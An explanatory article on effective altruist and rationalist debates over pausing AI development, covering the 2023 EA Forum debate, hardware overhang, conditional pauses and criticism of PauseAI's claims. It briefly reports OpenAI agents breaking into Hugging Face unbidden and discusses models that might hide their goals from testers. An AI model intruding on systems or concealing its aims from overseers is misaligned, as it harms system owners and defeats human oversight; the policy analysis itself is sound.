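# Effective altruist and rationalist critiques of pause advocacy strategy

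## What do pause campaigners want, and what was the 2023 debate about?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and AI risk is one of its main causes. It overlaps a good deal with the rationalists, a community centred on the website LessWrong and some blogs, whose members care about sound reasoning and began worrying about AI early. Many people in both groups think advanced AI could kill everyone or take control of the future away from humanity.

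Some people with this fear want AI development stopped, but others oppose a pause. Some opponents think a badly designed halt would increase the danger, for instance by holding back careful companies while careless ones catch up. Others worry more about the campaign than the policy, and expect public pressure to undermine better options.

In this debate, a pause is a halt to training AI models above some limit, usually on the computing power ("compute") used in training. This definition doesn't specify who halts, for how long, or what has to happen before they start again, and people on opposite sides often had different answers in mind.

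### The open letter and PauseAI

A few people in these communities had raised the idea before 2023. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that not building dangerous AI was an option at least worth considering. That she had to argue for this suggests how marginal the option was.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter. Its signatories, about 30,000 people including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, called on AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model and the best then available. No leading company stopped training. In a policy brief, *Policymaking in the Pause*, the institute also recommended that governments address AI risks through measures including outside audits, controls on access to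 computing power, national AI agencies and liability for harm.

The letter did help start a protest movement. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, took the idea from it and founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in May 2023. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, PauseAI is now a network of local organisations that all demand a "temporary pause on the training of the most powerful general AI systems". Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist with a background in effective altruism, founded and leads the American group, PauseAI US.

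In 2023 Elmore asked for a global moratorium on frontier models (those at or near the highest capability yet reached). It would be temporary, but it would last until it is safe to proceed rather than for a fixed period such as six months. Companies would have to prove that their products are safe, whereas at present other people have to prove that they are dangerous. This is an *unconditional* pause because it would start at once, whatever tests of current models show. A *conditional* pause would start only when tests show that a model has reached a set level of danger.

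### The debate on the EA Forum

Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism announced a debate on the subject on 8 September 2023. He borrowed the format loosely from Cato Unbound, an online magazine that runs a lead essay followed by invited replies. Eleven people had agreed to take part, as individuals and without speaking for their employers. Three posts opened the debate on 16 September, more followed almost daily until the 25th, and the blogger Scott Alexander agreed to write a summary at the end. The index of posts on the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* page has nine of the eleven as authors; Buck Shlegeris of the safety group Redwood Research and an anonymous professor are missing from it. The nine took these positions:

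- David Manheim, in *What's in a Pause?* (2023), wanted an international moratorium run by a body with the power to ban dangerous models, and could support none of the concrete pause proposals then on offer.
- Nora Belrose, in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), argued that any pause governments were likely to adopt would raise the risk of catastrophe, and opposed a global one too.
- Thomas Larsen, of the Center for AI Policy, did not want a pause yet; he wanted a US regulator that could license frontier projects and stop them in an emergency.
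- Zach Stein-Perlman, of the research group AI Impacts, wanted the leading companies to save their slowing down for the period just before dangerous systems arrive.
- Rob Bensinger, in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023), wanted a long, global pause, because nobody knows how to make smarter-than-human AI safe.
- Matthew Barnett, of the forecasting group Epoch AI, feared a pause that would never end.
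- Elmore wanted campaigners to take the case for a pause to the public.
- Quintin Pope, of Oregon State University, saw concentrated power as the main danger and opposed rules that would favour a few large companies.
- An anonymous researcher at a major AI company favoured a conditional pause and opposed public pressure for any pause at all.

The debate's participants did not argue with one another much. Alexander wrote in *Pause For Thought* (2023) that "most people posted their manifesto and went home." The exception was the thread under Belrose's essay, which ran to 167 comments. In one exchange there, a commenter, Gerald Monroe, cited the spread of nuclear weapons as evidence that a pause is impossible. Manheim answered that arms treaties had kept the number of nuclear states lower than it would have been, and pointed to the bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning. He later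 conceded that Monroe had persuaded him a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had thought.

### Alexander's five positions

Alexander found at least some agreement on what a working pause would look like. Governments would ban models above some threshold, such as those trained with more compute than GPT-4, and would leave smaller models alone or regulate them more lightly. They would enforce the ban at home by tracking high-performance chips, and abroad by refusing to export chips to countries that did not join. Beyond that, he sorted opinion into five positions.

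The *simple pause* is what the letter requested. Companies would stop for six months, or perhaps somewhat longer, and then resume. This requires only their consent. The organisers could not find anyone to defend it, though many of the participants had signed the letter. Alexander's explanation was that the letter was a compromise, and that each person signed to support some other position it partly expressed.

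The objections to the six-month pause were practical. Most people thought that companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Manheim added, in the comments under Bensinger's post, that a company sure of the end date would keep building infrastructure and collecting data. A company facing open-ended regulation would be less comfortable doing so, because it might never get permission to train the model. Unused computing power would also build up during the pause, which could allow a sudden jump in capability afterwards (a *hardware overhang*). The companies most worried about safety were also the most likely to comply, so they would lose ground to the rest. Manheim thought the six-month pause was "more like a distraction" than a serious proposal, though he granted that it had begun to widen the range of ideas politicians could take seriously.

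Bensinger was a partial exception. He thought a voluntary, temporary halt was "an obviously good idea" that did not go nearly far enough, and that even a few months might be useful if governments used them to prepare something stronger. He was defending the six-month pause as a first step, since nobody in the debate defended it as a complete plan.

In a *surgical pause*, the leading developers choose when to stop and for how long. Alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, may go better when researchers have advanced models to experiment on. The developers would therefore stop just before dangerous AI arrives, for slightly less time than their lead over competitors. If China were two years behind, Alexander wrote, the West should pause for 1.9999 years. A single leading company could in theory do this alone, and OpenAI and an earlier incarnation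 of DeepMind had promised something similar. But developers would need to know how close dangerous AI is and how big their lead is, and nobody may know either when the time comes. The anonymous researcher's conditional pause addresses the first problem by tying the pause to a test of capabilities. Evaluators would test whether a model can copy itself and keep itself running without help, and the developer would stop once the model managed, for example, 80% of the component tasks with 80% reliability.

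A *regulatory pause* lasts until governments have built the institutions to decide which models are safe. Alexander compared the regulator that Manheim had in mind to the US Food and Drug Administration. It would readily approve small models and trivial new uses of old ones, and examine frontier models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. Manheim wanted every country to immediately pass laws that would, from 2025, ban training or deploying any system larger than GPT-4 without review by an international body. Alexander thought regulators usually prevent the harm they target, but also prevent many good things, and gave the near-disappearance of new American nuclear plants after 1975 as an example. That tradeoff is bad if the worst AI can do is produce spam, but possibly good if AI can end the world, unless an AI system can deceive its testers or do harm during testing.

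People who expect exactly that have only one option left, a *total stop*, which is by far the most demanding position. Countries outside the agreement have to be persuaded or coerced into complying, and the limit has to keep falling as chips improve and training methods become more efficient. Eventually a laptop will be enough to build the AI that the stop is meant to prevent, and governments would then have to restrict ordinary computers or accept that somebody will build it. Alexander thought a total stop might delay such AI by a few decades.

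Belrose's position, *no pause*, requires no new institutions, but it depends on a forecast that alignment research is going well enough at its present pace and that a pause would damage it.

### Alexander's verdict and Elmore's objection

Alexander weakly favored a regulatory or surgical pause. He wanted a strong one if many countries would join, and otherwise a weaker one designed to keep hostile countries from getting ahead. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but he also thought that without AI, the next hundred years would more likely than not end in extinction or severe social decline, so he did not want a halt to last too long. He was not persuaded by the argument that China would never agree, because he thought governments could open negotiations and sign only if enough others did. He acknowledged that much depended on whether alignment research needs better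 models, and the handful of researchers he had asked told him they still had plenty of work to do with GPT-4.

Elmore replied in an email, which Alexander printed in a footnote. She thought he had relied too much on opponents' distinction between a "mere" pause and a regulatory one. She wrote that the people actually campaigning for a pause mostly want a long one, in which alignment research could succeed or governments could put effective rules in place, and which would at least keep people alive in the meantime if alignment turned out to be impossible. She also wanted him to consider that possibility properly, since he seemed to assume that AI would eventually be built.

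The objection is fair. Her demand spans two of Alexander's categories, the regulatory pause and the total stop, and which one it becomes depends on what researchers discover during the pause. The campaigners were not asking for the simple pause, which was the easiest of the five to argue against. Manheim, who was not a campaigner, had a similar complaint after the debate: many opponents were opposing something different from what supporters had in mind. The confusion persisted, and the EA Forum post *Deconfusing Pauses* distinguishes a moratorium, meant to prevent human-level AI for a long time, from slowing, which buys time through ordinary regulation and does not need every country to agree.

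### How far apart the two communities were

Clearer terms would not have produced agreement. *Would a slowdown in AI capabilities development decrease existential risk?*, from an AI safety FAQ, calls people concerned about AI safety "deeply divided" on the question. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the most influential rationalist writer on AI risk, was at one end of the debate. He had called in TIME magazine for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Bensinger, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took much the same view. He thought it mattered little whether the most or the least responsible company built smarter-than-human AI first, because he expected disaster either way. On that premise, the worry about careful companies losing their lead hardly counts, but the anonymous researcher rejected the premise outright.

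Manheim concluded that the disagreement was mostly about predictions and only slightly about values: people who were optimistic about alignment opposed pausing, and most pessimists were open to evidence that particular systems were safe. He found this encouraging because evidence would keep coming in. The anonymous researcher's case suggests it was not quite so simple. This contributor wrote that becoming more optimistic or pessimistic about alignment would not change their view of a pause, because what matters is whether pausing does better than the alternative. Support for a pause can also fall as one becomes more likely. After OpenAI agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026, *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* described a pause or slowdown as having become pretty likely. Its author had advocated pausing until then but had grown more wary of it.

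### Policy, slogan and organisation

The participants often ran together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether a pause is good policy. The answer depends on its terms and on how closely the version governments adopt matches the one its supporters describe. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, the largest EA-aligned funder of AI safety work, discussed the possible difference between the two in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He argued that if the rules had enough loopholes, compliance would be voluntary in practice, and the people most concerned about the risks might drop out of AI development while the least concerned raced ahead. He found it much harder to say whether such partial pauses would be good.

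Someone can think a worldwide halt ideal and still choose not to demand a "pause" in public. Leahy and Gabe complained in October 2023 that too many people wanted progress to stop but judged this infeasible, and publicly backed milder measures so that others would take them seriously. Elmore preferred the word "pause" because it is short and hard to misunderstand. The anonymous researcher wanted governments to require a pause under certain conditions, and expected a mass campaign to drop those conditions. Stein-Perlman was also hesitant, writing in the EA Forum thread *Am I taking crazy pills?* that he feared most early victories for a pause campaign would not help bring about the long-term measures he wanted, such as global monitoring of compute and testing of models during training.

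Another question is whether the existing groups deserve money and volunteers. The anonymous researcher did not trust the pause advocates of 2023 to choose good strategies, and counted this as a further reason for discomfort, beyond the general case against public campaigns. The groups' methods have since diverged. According to PauseAI, the founders of Stop AI set up their own organisation in 2024 because PauseAI's leaders would not let them break the law, and Stop AI's members have since blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. ControlAI, set up in 2023, holds no demonstrations; it buys advertising and collects the signatures of British legislators. A donor who wants a global pause and believes in campaigning for it still has to decide which of these groups to fund, if any.

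## Could a pause make AI more dangerous?

The best-known argument that a pause would add to the danger, hardware overhang, concerns the day the pause ends.

### How an overhang builds up

Suppose governments ban only training runs above a certain amount of computing power. Chipmakers keep designing faster chips, data centres keep buying them, and researchers keep finding training methods that get more out of each chip. Nobody can use these gains to train a larger model while the ban lasts. When governments lift it, companies can use all the accumulated gains in the next training run, and capability that would have arrived over several years arrives in one jump.

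Belrose thought that almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI came from fast takeoff, in which capability rises too quickly for people to notice and correct mistakes. If each model is only slightly better than the last, developers can use the old one, which they have tested, to help check the new one. After a big jump, they have no tested model of comparable ability to check the new one with.

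The size of the jump would depend on what one counts, and Belrose counted hardware. Computation per dollar on graphics chips had doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 16 in ten years and 256 in twenty.

The anonymous researcher also included algorithmic progress, using estimates from Epoch AI. Better algorithms were cutting the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 2.5 a year, and cheaper hardware contributed another factor of 1.32 (equivalent to Belrose's doubling every 2.5 years), for a combined factor of 3.3 a year. At that rate, after a two-year pause, a company with an unchanged budget could train as if it had about 11 times the money. If algorithms stalled during the pause, the factor would be only 1.7. For a five-year pause, the factors are about 390 with algorithmic progress and 4 without it.

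For a short pause, "hardware overhang" is a slightly misleading name because most of the overhang comes from software. Elmore herself described the problem this way. She called it the one major potential harm of a pause and granted that it could conceivably make a pause too dangerous.

Both calculations hold budgets fixed, but companies may keep buying more chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause, assumes that installed computing power doubles every six months, a 16-fold increase in two years, not counting any improvement in algorithms. That pace is doubtful during a pause, because a company that isn't allowed to train a bigger model has less reason to buy the chips for one, especially if, as Manheim pointed out, it doesn't know when the pause will end. But it would still need chips to run its existing models for customers, which a ban on training would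 allow.

### Would algorithms stall?

Research since the debate suggests that algorithmic progress depends on large computers more than the 2023 estimates implied. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models with newer components replaced by older ones, and measured how much more computing power the older versions needed. Together, the improvements they tested produced less than a tenfold gain, and they judged that those they had not tested would multiply that gain by less than ten.

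The rest of the gain seems to appear only at scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as its predecessor at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two such changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. They extrapolated this from very small models, none above 29 million parameters. But *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly finds that the most important advances tend to need large amounts of computing power, though some smaller ones help at every scale.

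This partly supports the case for a pause. If developers cannot train large models, they will gain less from new methods and may find it harder to tell which ones are useful. However, somebody could still invent a method as important as the transformer during a pause. Its advantage would look modest in small experiments, and nobody would know how large it was until the limit rose. This resembles Elmore's fear that the next large training run might unexpectedly cross into superintelligence.

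AI systems can also do some of the research now. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds mixed evidence on whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold back software progress once AI does most of the work. A pause on training that still allowed existing models to be used for algorithm research might therefore let more software progress build up than the 2023 figures suggest.

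### Letting the pressure out slowly

Elmore's main remedy was a limit on the size of training runs that would rise on a schedule. She credited the idea to Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, who called it a "moving bright line". Regulators would allow somewhat larger runs at each step, so that companies could never make the whole delayed increase at once. She also suggested tighter control of chip production.

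The schedule would have to account for improvements in algorithms. At the anonymous researcher's rates, regulators would have to cut the permitted computing power by a factor of 2.5 every year to hold capability constant, so capability would rise even under a fixed limit. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, makes the same point about fixed limits and also envisages gradual increases, each conditional on a requirement being met. These conditions would be difficult to write, and Finke recommends a fixed initial period in which a new international organisation would work them out.

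Belrose doubted that governments would manage anything so careful, and expected political pressure to bring a pause to a rushed or haphazard end. Chip controls have political problems too. One commenter on *We're Not Ready* estimated that a hardware halt long enough to matter for ten years would effectively dismantle companies like Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. Another replied that these companies could develop the monitoring technology the halt would need.

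Even if none of these remedies works, the overhang doesn't settle whether a pause would make AI more dangerous, because faster progress afterward also means less time spent at each dangerous stage. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares this benefit with the risk of keeping a model in use during the pause. In its scenario, a pause lowers total risk if it starts before month 12.8 and raises it if it starts later. The result for early pauses assumes that risk rises in proportion to speed. If doubling the speed more than doubles the risk, catching up could make even an early pause harmful. Belrose's argument needs something like this stronger assumption, and it is hard to see how anyone could test it in advance.

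### The countries that don't stop

Belrose also assumed that a real pause would leave some countries out. She expected the researchers least worried about safety to work for laboratories there, many of them remotely. She thought illegal laboratories in the pausing countries would rent computers abroad, and governments outside the pause would spend heavily to get ahead. Progress in those countries would limit how long the pause could last.

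Stein-Perlman raised a related problem in an email quoted in *Pause For Thought*. Some people hope that a pause would last until human-level AI arrives, and that the final progress toward it would be slow, so that nobody could exploit the overhang. But if the United States ended the pause early because China was catching up, companies would exploit the overhang.

The American lead over China is shorter than the two years in Alexander's illustration. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead. A paused leader might stay ahead for longer than that, because followers learn a lot from the leader and would have less to learn from one that had stopped. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader and needs twelve months to catch up if the leader halts. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. These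 figures come from illustrative assumptions, but they suggest that a country pausing alone would have months before a rival caught up, and the campaigners want a far longer pause.

A pause by both countries would remove the follower's advantage if each could be sure that the other had stopped. Growing computing power is again a problem, because it lets a country that cheats move faster. Gan calculates that a follower would need twelve months to catch up secretly at the start of a pause, but less than six after two years. With the assumed monitoring costs, a voluntary agreement remains worthwhile to both sides for 18.9 months. Halving those costs extends this to 31.8 months.

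The most detailed recent proposal, Plan A, involves a much longer pause. Published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, it would have the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the safeguards could include giving each side switches to disable the other's new data centres, or building those centres in third countries, where a rival could destroy them without starting a world war. Monitoring looks feasible at present, since about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another.

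### A ban that never ends

Barnett worried that a pause might become indefinite. He estimated a 10–50% chance that governments would restrict advanced AI with no fixed end date and delay its spread by more than ten years. They might do this openly or by extending a temporary measure, as Germany did after announcing a three-month suspension of some nuclear power in 2011. They might also regulate AI so strictly that they effectively banned it. He thought companies required to prove a system safe might fail for decades, because the system could hide its intentions from any test. Because of the overhang, lifting a pause would become more frightening the longer it lasted.

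Barnett then asked what it would take to sustain such a ban. Based on one estimate of the brain's computing power, he thought it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10^24 operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computation had been halving every two or three years, so even if governments made hardware ten times as expensive, a decade of progress could cancel the increase. Countries that broke the ban could also become enormously rich, and governments have failed to stop tax havens, where the rewards are much smaller. He concluded that a ban lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state, though he was unsure about this and did not accuse campaigners of wanting one.

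The anonymous researcher thought governments could avoid this by also banning AI research and chip improvements, which would be much easier than watching everyone. Alexander was more dismissive in *Pause For Thought*, arguing that global treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or they don't work, and that voters who dislike AI would stop supporting a ban once it interfered with their laptops. Manheim had told Belrose that most treaties do some good without achieving everything, and that none so far had led to global tyranny.

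Barnett replied that an AI ban differs from other restrictions because it can have no exceptions. A ban in the United States is not enough if somebody can train the system in Switzerland. He is right about a permanent ban, but it doesn't follow that governments would go to such lengths to keep one. They seem more likely to give up, as Alexander predicted, and the danger then is a disorderly end to the pause and whatever overhang has built up. Manheim's examples of partial success are some comfort, as a treaty that delayed AI for ten years before lapsing would still have been useful.

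Pope feared concentrated power for a different reason. He expected AI to be easier to control than people, which would give governments and rich companies large numbers of very loyal workers. He thought the effect of a pause would depend on which companies it covered. Stopping all the leading companies equally would let others catch up and probably spread power, while stopping only half of them would let the other half pull further ahead. He objected most to an approval body with wide discretion, because political factions would compete to control it and it would have a reason never to admit that alignment was solved. He wanted its decisions to rest only on narrow, measurable safety concerns. His argument is about how to design regulation, and a pause campaigner could accept nearly all of it.

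### Stop now, or stop when tests show danger?

A conditional pause avoids some of these problems by starting later. Like the surgical pause, it would leave safety researchers with stronger models to study. The anonymous researcher thought it might also last longer, because people who had seen more dangerous systems would support it more firmly. It would also be easier to get adopted, because nobody would have to give up anything they are already doing. The risk is stopping too late. To reduce that risk, the researcher proposed setting the threshold low enough, for example at passing 10 of the 12 self-copying tasks set by ARC Evals, an evaluation group.

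Elmore had three objections to waiting. Nobody knows where the last safe point is. If a pause began at the very edge of superintelligence, a single violation could be fatal, so there should be a cushion. And winning support for a pause takes an unknown amount of time, so aiming for a precise moment is risky. Manheim similarly told the anonymous researcher that treaties take years to negotiate, so people who expect danger soon should be pushing already. The researcher agreed that they should push now, but for a conditional rule.

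Karnofsky agreed partly with both sides. In *We're Not Ready*, he wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would immediately pause AI development, including chip production and work on algorithms. It might then spend decades alternating between small advances and further pauses. Because most people did not share his views, he preferred to build agreement around conditional pauses. He still thought that an American law against training runs larger than the current ones would probably be good if it had broad public support, even if it did not restrict hardware. He thought an executive order that the next president was likely to cancel would be bad. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

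The main test of the conditional approach has gone badly. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if a model was about to reach a set level of danger before adequate safeguards were ready, and the anonymous researcher cited this as a sign of progress. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company dropped the promise in February 2026. An executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

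Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could not confidently call them safe, but the results did not prove they were dangerous. Longer studies were also inconclusive, and stronger models were out before the studies finished. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to put some of the planned safeguards in place alone. The policy did lead Anthropic to activate stricter protections in May 2025, while it was still unsure whether they were needed. Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noted that the policy had always let the company withdraw key commitments if its competitors made no similar ones.

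This supports Elmore's first objection, because the company that ran the tests could not tell whether its models had crossed the line. It is weaker evidence against the rule that the anonymous researcher wanted governments to impose on every company. Anthropic has since moved towards that position. In June 2026 it called for the world to have the option of a temporary pause. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes its conditions: several leading laboratories in several countries would have to stop together, and each would need to be able to verify that the others had. A month later, according to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

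*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds a practical reason not to wait. If a model is already dangerous to run, governments must control how people use it as well as stop further training, and controlling use takes more invasive measures.

### What better models have taught

Much of the case for waiting assumes that alignment research improves with better models. Belrose's remaining argument was that a pause would deny researchers those models and leave them with GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. She wrote that before 2020 the field had no general AI system to study and produced mostly theory, much of it misleading. She was also optimistic about current methods, because developers can see and change everything inside a neural network and because she thought training would almost surely weaken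 any secret plan to kill people, since such a plan doesn't improve the results that training rewards.

Others in the comments, including Steven Byrnes and Rafael Harth, disagreed, and the dispute went unresolved. They answered that a model could learn to say nice things to the people who have power over it while keeping different goals, in which case GPT-4's good manners proved very little about its goals.

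The complaint that a pause would leave researchers stuck is much weaker now. When Anthropic wrote its 2023 policy, language models were essentially chat programs. Now they use computers and carry out long tasks on their own, so researchers would have plenty to study during a pause starting in December 2026. The optimism about alignment has held up even less well. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone wanting them to, which is a much more serious failure than a chatbot being rude because a user talked it into it. The break-in doesn't show that a model was hiding long-term goals of the kind Byrnes and Harth described, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers have alignment under control. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, discussed the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence with Tom Reed in June 2026.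 He thought the plans could work, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would.

If Manheim was right that optimism about alignment drives the dispute, this evidence should have moved people towards a pause. The anonymous researcher denied that people's level of optimism would matter, except at the extremes. Someone nearly certain that alignment will succeed may want the benefits of AI sooner, and someone nearly certain that it will fail may prefer a permanent ban, however unlikely. Belrose also had objections that did not depend on optimism. In a note added to her essay, she argued that a global pause that did what campaigners wanted was unlikely, and that enforcing one would risk permanent tyranny.

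Manheim still seems closer to the truth about the second ground. Barnett, who shared the fear of tyranny, agreed that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a police state and said he would accept a police state if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. How much the danger of tyranny should count therefore depends on how likely the catastrophe is. The overhang argument depends on whether gradual progress is much safer than sudden progress. Belrose thought it was, and considered a jump in capability the worst thing a pause could cause. Bensinger expected disaster at either speed, so he thought a possible jump later was a weak reason not to stop now.

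## Does public pressure help the cause or set it back?

Someone who wants a pause can still doubt that campaigning for one is wise. Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, expressed this doubt in a 2023 conversation with Elmore, which jacobjacob published as *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. He had come to think that pausing was better than not pausing, but he wasn't convinced that advocating a pause would make the world better, because political actions so often have the opposite of their intended effect. Elmore knew a protest organiser who was unsure about a pause but more confident that people should call for one.

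### Elmore's case for protest

Campaigners call work within institutions, such as taking a job at an AI company or advising officials, the *inside game*. Protests and public campaigns are the *outside game*. Elmore argued in the 2023 debate that effective altruists working on AI were relying almost entirely on the inside game. She thought this was partly a habit from the years before ChatGPT, when most people dismissed AI risk as science fiction.

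Elmore's model was animal welfare campaigning. The Humane League holds protests and persuades food companies to adopt better welfare standards. More radical activists may break into a farm at night, rescue some animals and film the rest. A company that fears this has more reason to sign a moderate pledge. Elmore expected AI companies to behave similarly. With enough pressure, they might beg outside evaluators to test their models, whereas evaluators currently have to worry about losing access. Calling for a moratorium would also make milder proposals, such as licensing, look more reasonable.

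She thought "pause" was harder to twist than the alternatives. Someone could use "align AI" to justify building more powerful systems, and "regulate AI" could mean almost anything. A pause until AI is safe also puts the burden of proof on the companies. In the conversation with Miles, she said a slogan loses specificity but not correctness. People who see "Pause AI" on a placard learn that AI is dangerous and that there is a solution that doesn't involve building it, even if they learn nothing about how a pause would work.

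Miles was less comfortable with slogans. His placard at a protest outside Meta read "Careful Now", because he could think of little else he fully endorsed that would fit on a sign. He also disliked combining arguments about extinction with older complaints about technology, since opponents can answer the weakest argument and appear to win.

Some evidence suggests that radical groups help moderate ones. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* cites research on Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the blockades, and the group itself said they had failed. But the protests made insulation a much more prominent issue, and moderate groups then won changes in policy. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which did the research, warned that radical groups can also hurt moderate ones, especially if activists turn to violence.

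### Five costs of success

The anonymous researcher thought that most public campaigns fail because they never reach enough people. A successful one would create more will to act, which the researcher called a huge advantage, but it would also have five drawbacks.

The first problem is lost nuance. A message to the public can only be about five words long, so the public would demand an unconditional pause even if a conditional one were better. Moderates could in theory use the pressure to win a more sensible policy, as in Elmore's animal welfare example. The researcher thought this only works when the right policy is fairly clear, and that in AI alignment it isn't.

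The second harm would be to the companies' safety research. Under heavy public pressure, companies would do the safety work that looks best, which isn't necessarily the work that helps most. Good alignment research tends to be technical and hard to explain, so companies would do less of it. In the extreme case, compliance and public relations departments would replace the safety teams. The researcher believed that the best alignment work happens inside the companies, and thought this harm alone justified opposing a public campaign.

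Governments would have the same problem. The researcher tentatively cited environmentalism, where governments have banned plastic straws and opposed nuclear power. In a hypothetical AI case, the public turns against RLHF, which trains models on human ratings of the models' answers. Governments then regulate it heavily, and companies switch to having AI systems improve themselves, which would be much more dangerous.

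The last two costs are controversy and deadlock. It is very hard to reach a large part of the public without becoming controversial, and once an issue is both prominent and controversial, governments may be unable to pass measures they would otherwise have passed quietly.

The researcher worked at one of the companies that such a campaign would target, and the harm the researcher considered decisive was to those companies' own safety teams. That is a conflict of interest, but the job also gave the researcher a close view. Companies were already choosing some of their public statements based on how people worried about AI risk would react. By 2026, though, former insiders were describing a different threat to safety work. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety,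 because falling behind would hurt it too much. Public pressure could make companies spend more, even if some of the money were spent badly.

Elmore had accepted the risk of controversy and called it the biggest downside of advocacy. In her nightmare scenario, Donald Trump says he wants to "Pause AI", and his opponents turn against the idea overnight. She didn't think campaigners could do much about this beyond building a broad coalition, and expected AI to become political with or without them. The researcher replied that people kept asserting this without arguing for it.

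Another objection concerns timing. In a comment under Elmore's account of a 2024 protest, a reader quoted the researcher Carl Shulman, who ranked an early pause far down the list of things to ask politicians for. He thought it would take a lot of political capital relative to its benefit, and that a voluntary pause now might prevent one later, when it would matter more. Elmore thought this was backwards, because a pause would become more popular as people got used to the idea.

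### Demanding rules instead

Soon after the debate, Stephen Clare proposed on the EA Forum that campaigners stop asking for a pause and demand very strict safety rules. He compared them with opponents of new housing in England, who rarely say they are against houses but argue that new ones should be affordable and attractive and shouldn't destroy habitats. The Campaign to Protect Rural England helped shape a planning system in which developers get permission infrequently and often with onerous conditions. AI campaigners could similarly ask for independent audits, ethics reviews, public risk reports and compensation for people who lose their jobs. Companies would have to prove a model is safe before releasing it. Clare thought this would be easier to win than a pause and closer to what most people worried about AI want, which is safe progress.

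Surveys from 2023 offer him some support. Rethink Priorities, an effective altruist research group, found that 51% of Americans would support a pause on AI research and 25% would oppose it. YouGov had found 58–61% in favour, with wording that Rethink Priorities considered less neutral. When Rethink Priorities asked whether the government should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, 70% said yes and 21% said no. The gap is sizeable, but respondents may have found regulation easier to accept because it could turn out to be mild.

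In reply to Clare, one commenter pointed out that successful campaigns against genetically modified crops had opposed the technology openly. Another thought climate change was a better comparison than housing, because AI involves international rivalry and AI companies are much more powerful than builders. Extinction Rebellion demanded that Britain reach net zero emissions by 2025, which helped make a target of 2050 seem moderate. These examples show that blunt demands can work, but the campaigns against modified crops are an awkward precedent for people who want to make AI safe rather than get rid of it.

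### Is PauseAI careless with facts?

Some people who would like a pause won't support PauseAI because they don't trust its claims. One LessWrong commenter complained that its website proposed requiring approval for models above a certain size and gave the example of one billion parameters, a size the commenter could have trained personally. Mikhail Samin, who runs his own AI safety project, objected to a claim on the site that criminals would more likely than not use AI to hack everything and make society collapse. He thought anyone who knew about cybersecurity would then dismiss the rest of the case. PauseAI's leaders changed the text after he spoke to them.

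Samin's best-known complaint is about a protest that PauseAI US held at OpenAI in February 2024. The previous month, OpenAI had removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, and news had come out that it would work with the Pentagon. In their announcement, the protesters demanded that OpenAI stop working with the Pentagon. In her first press release, Elmore wrongly said that OpenAI had changed its charter, which sets out its guiding principles. That would have been much more serious. Elmore wrote that she was horrified when she noticed. She spent hours tracking down the error, added notes to the corrected versions and told the protesters in the group chat.

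Samin thought the corrected announcement was still misleading because it did not mention that OpenAI was working with a Pentagon agency on open-source cybersecurity tools and discussing how to prevent suicide among veterans, or that its policy still prohibited using its models to develop weapons. Three or four pro-Palestinian activists came to the protest because they thought it was against military uses of AI. Elmore said she was chagrined and had been too close to the subject to realise that people would assume the work involved weapons. But Samin had told her in January that readers without the context might be misled. Elmore rejected his original charge of deception, and he later changed his post's title after other commenters said that the word implied intent.

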